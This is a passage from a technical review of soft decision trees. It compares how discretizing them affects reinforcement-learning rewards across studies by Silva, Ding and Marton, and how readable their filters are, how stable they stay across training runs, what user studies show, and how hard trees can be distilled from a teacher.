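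The choice of feature also depends on the units. With the angle in degrees, the same CartPole rule has a weight of about 0.05 on the angle and 1 on the angular velocity, so discretization would keep the angular velocity. Two soft trees that behave identically can therefore become different hard trees. Putting all the features on a common scale before training would remove this dependence on units, but discretization would still discard the other features.

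The printed procedure also has a problem with negative weights. Silva and colleagues write the first step as an argmax over the weights without taking absolute values, as do Ding and colleagues. Taken literally, a node with a weight of −3 on the angle and 0.1 on the cart's position would keep the position, even though the angle's weight is 30 times as large in absolute value. If every weight were negative, the procedure would change the one it kept to +1, which reverses the test. A correct version would choose the weight with the largest absolute value and keep its sign. The software may well do this, but a reader who followed the formulas in the two papers would get worse trees than necessary.

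### Silva and colleagues' results

Silva and colleagues trained soft trees by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. They tried trees with 2 to 32 leaves on four tasks, ran each setting with five random seeds, and discretized the agents with the highest average reward. Besides ordinary trees, they tested rule lists, which are trees where one branch of every node leads straight to a leaf. They also fitted a conventional hard tree to the actions of the best model in each task.

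Two of the tasks are LunarLander and the longer version of CartPole, which has a maximum score of 500. In the wildfire task, two drones follow two spreading fires, and the reward is less negative the closer they stay. The last task is a small battle in the computer game StarCraft II, in which three units hunt for enemies.

| Model | CartPole | LunarLander | Wildfire | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
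| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| Soft tree, discretized | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Soft rule list | 500 | 84.5 | −32.3 | 11.3 |
| Soft rule list, discretized | 414.4 | −78.4 | −39.8 | 0.7 |
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Hard tree fitted to the best model's actions | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

Discretization barely changed the performance of the soft tree for CartPole and only slightly reduced that of the tree for the wildfire task. In LunarLander, the soft tree scored better than the network, but the discretized tree did far worse than both. Silva and colleagues describe their discretized trees as competitive with the best network on both CartPole and LunarLander, but this is true only of CartPole. A soft model's score can be a poor predictor of how its discretized version will perform: the rule list for StarCraft II had the highest reward of any model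 before discretization and nearly the lowest afterwards.

### Ding and colleagues' results

Ding and colleagues trained soft and cascading trees to imitate hand-written rules, then discretized them and averaged the results over five training runs. They designed the cascading trees to represent more complex policies with a simpler model. In a cascading tree, each leaf of the first tree holds two weighted sums of the inputs, and the sums from the most probable leaf become the inputs of the second tree. The second tree can reuse these sums at all its nodes, so the whole model can have fewer parameters than one large soft tree.

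The table shows how discretizing the soft trees and both parts of the cascading trees changed their reward and their agreement with the teacher.

| Task and tree | Agreement before | Agreement after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, soft, depth 2 | 94.1% | 49.7% | 500 | 39.9 |
| CartPole, soft, depth 3 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 500 | 42.5 |
| CartPole, soft, depth 4 | 94.3% | 50.1% | 500 | 40.4 |
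| CartPole, cascading, depths 1 and 2 | 95.4% | 83.8% | 500 | 497.8 |
| CartPole, cascading, depths 2 and 1 | 95.6% | 89.0% | 500 | 500 |
| CartPole, cascading, depths 2 and 2 | 96.6% | 81.9% | 500 | 488.8 |
| LunarLander, soft, depth 4 | 85.4% | 54.8% | 58 | −237 |
| LunarLander, soft, depth 5 | 87.6% | 51.6% | 191 | −94 |
| LunarLander, soft, depth 6 | 88.7% | 60.2% | 193 | −172 |
| LunarLander, soft, depth 7 | 88.9% | 62.7% | 194 | −233 |
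| LunarLander, cascading, depths 2 and 2 | 88.2% | 64.4% | 107 | −230 |
| LunarLander, cascading, depths 2 and 3 | 88.3% | 35.9% | 169 | −130 |
| LunarLander, cascading, depths 3 and 2 | 90.4% | 64.6% | 200 | 7 |
| LunarLander, cascading, depths 3 and 3 | 90.4% | 46.8% | 173 | −211 |

CartPole has only two actions, so guessing would give an agreement of about 50%. After discretization, trees of three different depths all had an agreement of about 50% and a reward of about 40, and the agreement hardly varied between training runs. If discretization had scrambled each tree differently, the results should have varied much more, so it looks as though nearly all the trees had turned into the same poor rule. That rule could well be a test on the angle alone, since it would agree with the teacher only about half the time whenever the angular velocity decides the right action.

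The cascading trees did much better on CartPole, but discretization also removed much less from them. Ding and colleagues' parameter counts show that it leaves the weighted sums in the first tree's leaves intact. In the smallest cascading tree, it reduced the number of parameters only from 38 to 32, and 16 of those 32 are the weights in these sums. A node in the second tree tests a single "feature", but this feature is still a weighted sum of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, so the discretized cascading tree still has oblique splits. Its success on CartPole is evidence that the soft trees failed because they lost their weighted sums.

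On LunarLander, even the cascading trees usually failed after discretization. Only one of the four still had a positive reward, and its reward fell from 200 to 7. When Ding and colleagues discretized just one of a cascading tree's two parts, the average reward was negative in seven of eight cases.

These experiments also help to separate the loss caused by discretization from the loss caused by hardening. Ding and colleagues predict from the most probable leaf of each part of a cascading tree even before discretization, and the scripts in their public code use the same readout for soft trees. The "before" columns therefore probably describe trees that already give each input a single path. Ding and colleagues report that most nodes on the most probable path of their LunarLander trees had probabilities close to 1. If so, nearly all of the loss comes from reducing each node to one feature,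 and very little from hardening.

### Marton and colleagues' results

In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) compared discretized soft trees with their own method SYMPOL, which trains a hard tree with single-feature tests from the start. They also compared SYMPOL with a hard tree fitted to the actions of a trained network. They trained each type of model five times, for a million steps each time, and tested it on five episodes per run.

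Three of their five control tasks are new here. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-part arm up to a certain height and loses a point for every step it takes. In Pendulum, the agent has to swing a pole up and hold it there, and the best possible reward is close to zero. The third is a version of mountain car in which the agent also chooses how hard to accelerate.

| Model | CartPole | Acrobot | LunarLander | Mountain car | Pendulum |
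|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |
| Soft tree | 500 | −77 | −124 | −4 | −310 |
| Soft tree, discretized | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 |
| Hard tree fitted to the network, depth 5 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 |
| Hard tree fitted to the network, depth 8 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
| Hard tree trained directly (SYMPOL) | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |

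Discretization lowered the reward in every task, most of all on CartPole and Pendulum. The mountain car result provides almost no evidence about the effect of conversion, because the soft tree had not learned the task and its reward could not fall much.

Marton and colleagues also express the losses as effect sizes. They subtract the converted model's reward in test episodes from the trained model's reward in validation episodes, and scale the difference by the spread of the results. A value above 0.8 usually counts as large. The average over the five tasks was 3.1 for discretized soft trees and 0.04 for soft trees without any conversion. Pendulum (7.6) and CartPole (4.1) account for most of the 3.1, so the average overstates the typical loss, but the loss was at least moderately large on all five tasks.

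Marton and colleagues repeated the comparison with A2C, another reinforcement learning algorithm, and discretization lowered the CartPole score even more. The soft tree again scored 500, but the discretized tree scored 11 because the pole fell almost at once.

The discretized trees were very small, which may make them look better than they are. The soft trees for CartPole had a depth of 7 and 255 nodes each, including leaves. After discretization, Marton and colleagues removed every test whose outcome was already determined by an earlier test or the feature's range, which left an average of 14 nodes. For example, a node that tests whether the angle is above −0.1 has no effect on inputs that have already passed a test for an angle above 0. In the soft tree, these two nodes might have given the other features quite different weights, so both could have been useful. Much of the discretized tree's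 simplicity therefore comes from losing parts of the policy.

### Why the CartPole results differ

The same conversion on the same task left a reward of 499.5 in Silva and colleagues' study, about 40 in Ding and colleagues' and 128 in Marton and colleagues'. One suggestion is that trees trained directly by reinforcement learning lose less reward when discretized than trees that imitate a teacher. The first two results fit this idea, since Silva and colleagues trained their trees directly and Ding and colleagues trained theirs by imitation. However, Marton and colleagues' trees lost almost three quarters of their reward, although they were also trained directly and with the same algorithm as Silva and colleagues' (proximal policy optimization).

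Tree size could also matter, because each additional node is another chance to send an input the wrong way. Marton and colleagues' CartPole trees had 127 inner nodes. Silva and colleagues list a tree with two leaves as their best for CartPole, but the caption of their full CartPole tree mentions two redundant nodes, which a two-leaf tree could not have. The tree was probably small either way. However, Ding and colleagues' trees of depth 2 had only three inner nodes and did no better than deeper ones, so a small size does not guarantee a better result.

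The choice of which trees to report may explain more. Silva and colleagues searched over sizes and discretized the best agent, while the other two studies average over all five runs of a chosen setting. Many soft trees can score 500 on CartPole, and some may happen to put most of their weight on one useful feature at each node. If discretized rewards vary this much, a single successful tree is weak evidence of how discretized trees usually perform.

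Tuning may have made Marton and colleagues' trees lose more in conversion. For each task, they tried 60 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest validation reward, but they measured that reward on the soft tree, so the search did not favour trees that would survive conversion. For CartPole, LunarLander and mountain car, the selected temperature was 1, the softest value available. However, they also replaced the usual sigmoid and softmax functions with versions that can set small weights to exactly zero. This should have made discretization less harmful, since it discards less from a node with fewer active features.

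None of the studies varied these factors one at a time, so the cause of the disagreement remains uncertain. But single-feature tests are clearly not the problem on CartPole, since SYMPOL's hard trees scored 500 with them, and one of Dahlin and colleagues' hard trees reached the maximum on the shorter version of the task with only three splits. On Pendulum, SYMPOL came close to the soft tree, with −323 against −310. Good single-feature trees exist for these tasks, but discretization does not search for them. It keeps one weight per node from a set that gradient descent trained to work together, and it does not retrain the thresholds or leaves.

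### Where discretized trees work

Discretization has still produced useful trees, and the best example is Silva and colleagues' wildfire tree. After discretization it scored −36.4, far better than the neural network's −86.7. It never moves a drone south or east, and it chooses between north and west using the distances to the fires in those directions. This policy makes sense because fires in the simulation always spread from the southeast to the northwest. The inputs are the distances north and west to each fire, plus a marker for which fire is closer, so a test on one input can be enough for a sensible decision, whereas in CartPole a sensible decision usually depends on the angle and the angular velocity together.

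Marton and colleagues also found that discretization caused little loss in one of five tasks in which an agent moves through a small grid. In this task, DistShift, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and discretization lowered the reward only from 0.954 to 0.932. In the other four, it removed between 31% and 69% of the reward. The goal and the lava in DistShift are always in the same places, and Marton and colleagues' own hard tree solved it by little more than following a wall, which is a simple policy and therefore easy to preserve.

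A second defence is that a discretized tree should be compared with other readable trees instead of with the soft tree. In all four of Silva and colleagues' tasks, the discretized tree beat a hard tree fitted to the best model's actions. It scored 499.5 against 66.3 on CartPole, the basis for their claim of a sevenfold improvement. But in Marton and colleagues' experiments, fitted trees of depth 5 beat the discretized ones in all five control tasks. Their fitted trees scored 446 and 476 on CartPole after learning from only 25 recorded episodes, so Silva and colleagues' figure of 66.3 was probably a poor result for this method. The sevenfold improvement may be due more to a weak comparison than to discretization.

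### Which tree the reader sees

Hardening keeps the weighted sums at the nodes, so a reader follows a path through nearly the same model that was evaluated, at least where the nodes route decisively. Those sums may still be hard to understand. Discretization replaces them, which produces a different policy. If someone quotes the soft tree's reward but shows the discretized tree as its explanation, the explanation may describe behaviour that the soft tree never had. In Ding and colleagues' CartPole experiment, the discretized tree would have disagreed with the teacher half the time, even though the soft tree agreed with it in 94% of cases.

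Researchers do use discretized trees in this way. Ding and colleagues advise against explaining an agent with a tree that imitates it, partly because of the losses from discretization. They instead interpret cascading trees that learned directly from rewards, but they show these trees in discretized form without reporting how well the discretized versions perform. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022), users describe a policy in ordinary English, and a network translates it into a decision tree. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy as a soft tree, which is discretized and shown to the user, as a tree or in words, to explain what the agent has learned. Starting from single-condition tests may help preserve the policy through discretization, but the explanation is accurate only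 if the discretized tree still acts like the improved soft tree.

The mismatch disappears if the discretized tree itself controls the agent, because the reader then sees the policy that acts. The relevant score is then that of the discretized tree, and researchers could also use it earlier, when they choose a tree's size and settings. A search like Marton and colleagues' would discretize each candidate before measuring its validation reward, which would favour soft trees that already rely on one main feature at each node.

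## What people can read from a soft tree

A reader who wants to understand a soft tree without converting it has to interpret its filters. Frosst and Hinton argue that people can do this, and describe two filters in words to show how. Other researchers trained the same tree several times to see whether the filters stay the same, and a few tested whether trees help users predict a model's decisions.

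### Two filters in words

Frosst and Hinton show an MNIST tree of depth 4, with 15 filters and 16 leaves. They draw each filter as an image and label each branch with the digits that are still likely below it. At the rightmost inner node, only 3 and 8 are still likely. The filter there responds to ink in the two gaps a writer would have to close to turn a 3 into an 8. This test is easy to explain in one sentence, and a person might have suggested it.

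The labels on the branches make this reading possible. The filter would give a 7 a score too, but that score would mean little because the nodes above send few 7s there. Filters near the root are probably harder to describe, since they have to divide ten digits into two groups, which no single pen stroke can do. Frosst and Hinton describe only one of the 15 filters, and it may be the clearest. The MNIST tree whose accuracy they report is also much larger, with a depth of 8 and 255 filters. Its lowest nodes have few images to learn from, so their filters may be noisier.

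Frosst and Hinton read the second filter, at the root of the Connect4 tree, as separating games with pieces on the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. They conclude that separating these games first helped the tree because the two kinds develop very differently.

This is a claim about the game as well as the tree, and the split has another possible explanation. The balance penalty is strongest at the root, so training favours a root filter that divides the positions about equally, and "edges or centre" may simply do that well. One could test the reading by sorting positions according to where their pieces lie and checking how often this matches the root's split. Frosst and Hinton don't report such a check for either filter.

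Both examples have inputs with a spatial layout. Frosst and Hinton say they favoured such inputs because the layout allows visualization. They do not describe any filters from the Letter tree, whose inputs are numerical attributes.

Their argument for soft trees does not depend on these two examples. To explain a classification, a reader lists the filters on the path to the leaf and the branch taken at each one. For a tree of depth 8, that means eight pictures and eight decisions. Each filter acts directly on the input, so the reader doesn't have to work out what a hidden unit represents.

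Frosst and Hinton compare this with two ways of explaining a network. One searches for an input that strongly activates a hidden unit, but this finds only one of many such inputs. The other fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, which requires a new model for every region of interest. A soft tree's filters have neither problem because they are the computation that produced the tree's answer. A list of them therefore cannot misrepresent how the tree works, although a reader may still misunderstand it.

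### How much there is to read

Each MNIST filter has 784 weights, one per pixel. In a tree of depth 8, the amount to read depends on the readout:

| Prediction to explain | Filters | Weights (without biases) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-leaf readout, one path | 8 | 6,272 |
| Averaged readout, all leaves | 255 | 199,920 |

The iris path from the first section needed two features and two thresholds, while the filter that separates 3 from 8 has 784 weights. But counting weights exaggerates the work of reading the filter, because people take in a picture as a whole, and neighbouring pixels with similar weights form regions that they can name.

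A verbal description of a node's filter leaves out most of the weights that affect the score. Suppose that ink in the two gaps of a 3 adds 2 to the score for "8", while hundreds of small weights elsewhere subtract 2.5 in total. The image then goes to the side for 3s, although a reader of the description would expect it to go to the side for 8s. A picture of the filter therefore suggests what the node tests, but the description has to be checked on a set of images to find out how often it predicts the node's choice.

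### When one path is enough

The single-leaf readout uses the most probable leaf. The filters on the path to a leaf determine its path probability, but they aren't always enough to establish that it is the most probable leaf. They are enough if the path probability is above one half, as the previous section explained. In a tree of depth 8, this holds if each node on the path gives its branch a probability of at least 0.917.

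When a leaf's path probability is below one half, the filters on its path can still be enough to show that no other leaf has a higher one. They determine how much probability goes to each side branch, and no leaf on a side branch can receive more than that branch's total. Suppose a tree of depth 2 sends an input right with probability 0.6 and then right again with probability 0.7. The leaf it reaches has a path probability of 0.42, and the two side branches have 0.40 and 0.18, so no other leaf can have a higher probability.

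Suppose the root's probability is 0.55 instead of 0.6. The leaf's path probability falls to 0.385, and the left half of the tree holds 0.45. If the left node splits its weight evenly, each of its leaves gets 0.225 and the original leaf is still the most probable. If the split is 0.9 to 0.1, one of its leaves gets 0.405 and determines the prediction. The explanation then depends on a filter that is not on the original leaf's path.

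In a larger tree, a side branch may contain many such filters. If every node on a path of depth 8 gives the next branch on the path a probability of 0.8, the leaf's path probability is 0.17. The other half of the tree has a total probability of 0.20, so showing that the leaf is the most probable may require filters from the 127 nodes in that half. The eight filters on the path still describe the route correctly, but they no longer explain why the tree used this leaf.

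A decisive path can also explain the averaged readout. If a leaf has a path probability of 0.6 and gives "8" a probability of 0.9, the average for "8" is at least 0.54, whatever the other leaves contain. Both readouts then predict "8", and the eight filters along the path are enough to show this.

Little is known about how often real trees meet these conditions. Frosst and Hinton don't report path probabilities. Ding and colleagues' LunarLander trees have nearly certain nodes, which is encouraging, but the paper gives no distribution. An engineer could easily report the path probability with each explanation, so that readers know when they can ignore the rest of the tree.

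### Weighted sums and single features

Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), raises three objections to the readability of soft trees. Each split combines many features, a reader has to follow several paths at once, and the leaves can't be read directly because the tree weights their outputs by path probability. On the first point, Marton cites Christoph Molnar's argument that people struggle to understand explanations with more than three dimensions.

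Marton illustrates the objections with two trees for CartPole, the pole-balancing task. The root of the hard tree tests whether the pole's angular velocity is at most −0.8. The root of the soft tree computes

σ(−1.14 · position − 0.30 · velocity + 0.94 · angle + 0.11 · angular velocity + 0.99)

where the first two features describe the cart and the other two describe the pole. The weights alone can mislead a reader. The angle has almost as large a weight as the cart's position, but in the standard simulation an episode ends once the pole leans by about 0.21 radians or the cart is 2.4 units from the centre. The angle can therefore change the sum by only about 0.2, while the position can change it by about 2.7.

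This root also supports the objection about multiple paths. When the cart is centred and the pole is upright and still, the sum is 0.99 and the sigmoid gives 0.73, so more than a quarter of the weight goes down the other branch. The single-leaf readout would leave only one path to follow, but with a root this soft, the filters on that path may not be enough to explain why that leaf was chosen.

The whole trees differ even more than their roots. Marton's hard tree has 59 nodes, 29 of which are tests, so a reader has to follow 29 features and 29 thresholds. Marton reduced the soft tree in the thesis to a depth of 4 to fit the drawing, but its 15 inner nodes still contain 75 weights and biases. A tree of depth 7, the depth used in the experiments, would have 635.

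However, the known rule from the section on accuracy also solves CartPole with a single oblique split, which is much shorter than either tree. Ding and colleagues give the main reply to the objection about weighted sums, arguing that an oblique tree may be easier to interpret than a tree of single-feature tests because it can have a simpler structure and fewer parameters.

Ding and colleagues also show that inspection can recover a known rule. They trained a cascading tree on CartPole by reinforcement learning and looked at the weighted sums that its first part computes. The weights on the pole's angle and angular velocity were much larger than those on the cart's position and velocity. They ignored the smaller weights, and the result was close to the known rule. This is better evidence than the Connect4 reading because there was a correct answer to compare it with, but knowing that answer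 in advance makes it easier to decide which weights to ignore.

Ding and colleagues were less certain about the mountain car task. The tree combined the car's position and velocity, and they suggest that the result could estimate either the car's future position or its previous one. These are quite different explanations of how the tree chooses its actions.

### What the bridge study calls interpretable

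*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* seems to contradict itself about whether soft trees are readable. Moayyedi and Yang write that their soft tree for two-feature data offers "little to none model interpretability", like the network they compare it with. But in their conclusion, they credit soft trees with "intrinsic interpretability".

Part of the disagreement with Frosst and Hinton is about whether a reader wants to understand one decision or the whole tree. A path through the two-feature tree has only six tests, each with two weights and a bias, so a single decision is fairly easy to follow and check. But the whole tree has 63 tests and 445 parameters, and a bridge manager who has to approve a maintenance policy needs to understand all of it, because one path doesn't show what the tree will do in other cases.

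The conclusion's claim of interpretability makes sense only for the much smaller hard trees that Moayyedi and Yang extract from soft ones. During training, they penalize the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero. They then harden the tree and simplify it in three steps:

1. Remove nodes whose weights are all close to zero, because such a node sends every input the same way.
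2. Remove branches that no input can reach, because the tests on the way to them contradict each other.
3. Replace a node with a leaf if both of its leaves give the same answer.

On the bridge task, this reduced a tree with 9,216 parameters to a single oblique split. If s₁ is the share of girders in the best condition and s₂ the share in the second best, the rule is to repair when

5.72 s₁ − 0.663 s₂ − 3.88 ≤ 0

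and to carry out only maintenance otherwise.

Even this rule is easy to misread. It switches from repair to maintenance when s₁ passes a threshold between 0.68 and 0.71, depending on s₂, so it roughly means "repair unless about 70% of the girders are in the best condition". The oblique split is almost a single-feature test, although its formula doesn't make this obvious. Moayyedi and Yang write that maintenance alone may be enough if the best condition is more common than the second best. But if 60% of the girders are in the best condition and 20% in the second best, the left side is about −0.58 and the rule calls for repair.

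A policy this small is also easier to edit than the original soft tree. Moayyedi and Yang added a rule that an agency might require, to rehabilitate the girders whenever more than 10% are in the worst condition. The average cost fell from 1,591 to 1,561 units, a difference that could be due to chance.

Other researchers have tried to make the splits sparse while keeping them soft. Marton describes a method by Blanquero and colleagues that uses one penalty to reduce the number of features in each split and another to reduce the number in the whole tree. Their trees became much sparser without losing much accuracy. This helps with the first of Marton's objections, but a reader still has to follow several paths.

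### Training the same tree again

Training a soft tree twice on the same data can produce different trees, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. To test how much this matters for trees that imitate a teacher, Ding and colleagues trained each type of tree five times with the same settings and compared the normalized weights of the nodes.

Their measure matches each node in one tree with the most similar node in the other. If l₁ to l_M are the weight vectors of the nodes in tree L, and x₁ to x_N are those in tree X, the distance is

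D(L, X) = (1/2M) Σ_m min_n ‖l_m − x_n‖₁ + (1/2N) Σ_n min_m ‖l_m − x_n‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two vectors. The printed version swaps two indices and describes M and N as numbers of trees. They must count nodes, though, for the measure to compare trees of different shapes, as Ding and colleagues do.

For example, suppose one tree has nodes with weights (0.75, 0.25) and (0, 1), and another has (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). The second nodes match. The first nodes differ by 0.25 in each weight, or 0.5 in total. The average over the two nodes is 0.25 in both directions, so the distance between the trees is 0.25.

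Ding and colleagues measured the distance from each trained tree to other copies and to trees with random weights. For LunarLander, they also wrote the teacher's rules as an oblique tree and measured the distance to that tree. For the cascading trees, they first converted the weights of the second part back into weights on the original inputs.

| Task and tree | Distance to another copy | Distance to a random tree | Distance to the teacher's tree |
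|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, soft, depth 3 | 0.21 | 0.90 | – |
| CartPole, cascading, depths 1 and 2 | 0.07 | 1.05 | – |
| CartPole, cascading, depths 2 and 2 | 0.19 | 1.03 | – |
| LunarLander, soft, depth 4 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| LunarLander, cascading, depths 2 and 2 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| LunarLander, cascading, depths 3 and 3 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

On CartPole, the copies were fairly similar. On LunarLander, the distance between two copies of the soft tree was more than half the distance between a copy and a random tree. The last column is more worrying, because the soft trees' weights were almost as far from the teacher's as random weights were, even though the trees agreed with the teacher on about 85% of actions. The larger cascading trees agreed on about 90% of actions but were slightly farther from the teacher's tree than from a random one.

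These results weaken the claim that a distilled tree explains its teacher. If two copies match the teacher's actions about equally often but explain the same action differently, they can't both be right about how the teacher chose it, and a high fidelity score doesn't show which one is, if either. Someone who trains only one tree won't notice the disagreement. Ding and colleagues advise against explaining an agent with a tree that imitates it, because of this instability and the losses from discretization.

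The results matter much less when the tree itself makes the decisions, as Frosst and Hinton intended. Its filters explain its own answers, even if another training run would have produced different filters. But instability would still weaken their conclusion about Connect Four. If "edges or centre" reflects something important about the game, it should appear at the root in most training runs, but they describe only one run.

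### What the distance misses

The measure can make trees look more different than they are. Reversing the sign of a node's weights and bias and swapping its two branches leaves every prediction unchanged, but the measure puts the old and new weights far apart. It also counts every node equally, including nodes that receive almost no inputs and so have weights that barely changed during training. If two features usually rise and fall together, training can put the weight on either one with little effect on the decisions.

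The measure can also make trees look too similar. It ignores where a node is in the tree, so two trees with the same tests in a different order may have a distance of zero although their paths look quite different. It doesn't compare the leaves either, so two trees could have identical splits and choose opposite actions. And because the weights are normalized, a node that sends each input almost entirely down one branch can look the same as one that divides most inputs almost evenly between both.

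Ding and colleagues partly make up for this with a second test that compares which features matter for particular decisions. They trained three soft trees of depth 5 on LunarLander with the same settings and gave them the same recorded episode. For each state, they measured the importance of the features in three ways:

- the sum of the weights on the most probable path
- the same sum with each node's weights multiplied by the probability of the branch taken
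- the gradient of the tree's output with respect to the features

The trees differed considerably on all three measures. The gradient is the most informative of the three because it depends only on how the output responds to the input. Swapped branches, reordered tests and unused nodes cannot affect it, so at least some of the instability must be in the trees' behaviour.

The three trees agreed with the teacher on 96% to 98% of actions, so poor copying is unlikely to explain the differences. However, the paper's main results give only 87.6% for soft trees of this depth, and Ding and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They also present the feature importances only as plots for a single episode, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

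Ding and colleagues instead interpret trees that learn directly from rewards, so there is no separate teacher to explain. But these trees may also change from one run to the next, and Ding and colleagues did not measure their stability.

### Tests with users

When researchers inspect a tree themselves, they don't learn whether other people can use it. Silva and colleagues tested this with an online questionnaire for 15 people. Each participant received a discretized tree, a discretized rule list and a simplified neural network as policies for CartPole. The previous section reported the rewards for the tree and the list. The sample network had no activation functions, and its weights were reduced to binary values, which made the arithmetic easier.

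For each policy, participants traced five states through the model and predicted what the agent would do. They then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was, and the researchers timed them. Silva and colleagues show the average ratings and times only in a chart, but they report the statistical tests:

| Comparison with the simplified network | Ratings | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| Discretized tree | higher (t = 6.02) | shorter (z = −4.07) |
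| Discretized rule list | higher (t = 4.24) | shorter (z = −5.23) |

All four differences have p-values below 0.0001. The test statistic for an overall difference in completion time was 26 out of a possible 30 with 15 people and three policies, so the order of the policies by completion time must have been nearly the same across participants. The statistics suggest that people rated the tree highest but finished fastest with the rule list.

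Silva and colleagues don't report how many predictions were correct, so the results show that people found the trees quicker and more pleasant to use, but not that they understood them better. The study compared the trees with a simplified network, and a different explanation of a network might have done better or worse against them. When participants saw the full network after the questionnaire, they said they would have given up if asked to use it.

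Nobody in the study saw a soft tree. Discretization had removed the weighted sums and branch probabilities, which might make a soft tree hard to read. The results support showing people small hard trees, but they are not direct evidence about the soft trees that Silva and colleagues trained before conversion.

Later studies have the same limitation. Tambwekar and colleagues compared discretized trees with explanations written in ordinary language or as programs. People predicted the agent's behaviour better with a tree than with text, but they preferred the text. Ratings like those in Silva and colleagues' study can therefore favour explanations that leave people with a poorer understanding of the agent.

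In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people used a decision tree to infer actions in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers measured the share of correct answers, response times and trust. They chose the tree because it had the clearest if-then rules. They tested no other model, so the study cannot show whether a soft tree or a network would have been harder to use.

In *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), people can edit the explanation of a neural network as well as read it. The system trains the network, then uses CART to fit a hard tree to its predictions. After a user edits the tree, the system converts it into a network for further training. The first layer of this network replaces the tree's yes-or-no tests with sigmoids, much as a soft tree does, but users see only hard rules.

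In a study of 43 people by Chen and colleagues, those who could edit the rules understood the model better than those who could only read them. In an earlier study of 14 people, most preferred rules that matched their own reasoning, even when the suggested rules were more accurate, and many had trouble choosing thresholds. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that reading a tree is not always enough to understand it, even when each test uses one feature and each input follows one path.

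A brief search found no user study that showed people a soft tree with its filters and branch probabilities, though one may exist. Tests of prototype trees or neural-backed trees would be only a partial substitute, because their readers see image patches or class names instead of weights. Researchers could test soft trees directly by giving people the eight filters on an MNIST path and asking them to predict which way new images will go at each node. Comparing those predictions with the tree's routing would show whether readings like "the gaps that turn a 3 into an 8" help people predict its decisions.

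## Comparisons with trees that are hard from the start

In the user studies above, people read only hard trees. If the reader will end up with a hard tree anyway, an engineer could train one from the start and avoid the losses from converting a soft one.

Frosst and Hinton's tree differs from an ordinary CART tree in three ways, which makes it difficult to tell what soft routing adds. Their tree learns from soft targets, routes inputs softly, and has oblique splits. A hard tree can also learn from soft targets and have oblique splits, so the tree needs to be soft only if soft routing itself makes it more accurate or easier to train.

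### Teaching ordinary trees with soft targets

CART doesn't need a gradient to learn from a teacher. In *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, Liu, Wang and Matwin fit CART to the teacher's raw class scores instead of the labels. They treat this as a regression problem with one output per class. Each split is the one that most reduces the spread of the scores within the two resulting groups, where the spread at a node with N examples is

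(1/N) Σ_n ‖z_n − z̄‖²

Here z_n holds the teacher's scores for example n, and z̄ is the average of these scores over the examples in the node. A leaf stores this average, and a softmax turns it into class probabilities.

| Maximum depth | MNIST, labels | MNIST, teacher's scores | Connect4, labels | Connect4, teacher's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 68.49% | 71.19% | 68.35% | 69.43% |
| 8 | 80.07% | 81.25% | 67.50% | 70.70% |
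| 10 | 84.50% | 86.55% | 70.44% | 73.42% |
| No limit | 87.4% | 88.28% | 77.57% | 79.06% |

The teacher helped at every depth, usually by one to three points. But Frosst and Hinton's soft tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% on MNIST without a teacher, 14 points more than the ordinary tree of the same depth. So most of the soft tree's advantage on MNIST must come from its routing, oblique splits or training method rather than from distillation.

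Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Rectified Decision Trees*, keep the teacher's class probabilities and change CART's rules to accept them. Each example's target y_n mixes the true label, with weight α, and the teacher's probabilities, with weight 1 − α. An ordinary tree finds the share of class k at a node by counting labels. A rectified tree averages the targets instead:

p_k = (1/N) Σ_n y_n(k)

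The Gini impurity is then 1 − Σp_k², as before. With α = 1, the tree is an ordinary one.

Suppose four images reach a node. Three are 8s, to which the teacher gives probabilities for "8" of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55, and the fourth is a 3, to which it gives 0.10. One split puts the two clear 8s on one side and the doubtful 8 with the 3 on the other. Another puts the doubtful 8 with one clear 8, and the other clear 8 with the 3. If impurity is calculated from label counts, both splits average 0.25. If it is calculated from the teacher's probabilities alone, they average 0.29 and 0.44, so the tree uses the first split. This extra precision matters most low in the tree, where a node has few examples and the label counts can take only a few values.

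The stopping rule also has to change. CART stops splitting a node when all its examples have the same label, but soft targets are almost never identical. A rectified tree stops when every example at the node has the same most probable class.

Li, Bai and colleagues tested the method on ten data sets with forests as teachers, and on MNIST with neural networks. To stop a forest from simply repeating the labels it had memorised, they trained it on four fifths of the data and had it label the remaining fifth, until every example had a target. These are some of their results:

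| Data set and teacher | Ordinary tree | Rectified tree | Teacher | Nodes, ordinary tree | Nodes, rectified tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 81.86% | 86.18% | 86.54% | 7,869 | 2,286 |
| Connect4, random forest | 71.73% | 76.69% | 75.38% | 18,152 | 8,813 |
| Letter, random forest | 85.65% | 86.01% | 91.56% | 2,752 | 2,464 |
| EEG, random forest | 82.88% | 83.02% | 81.50% | 1,858 | 1,948 |
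| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 87.55% | 88.57% | 99.42% | 5,957 | 5,173 |

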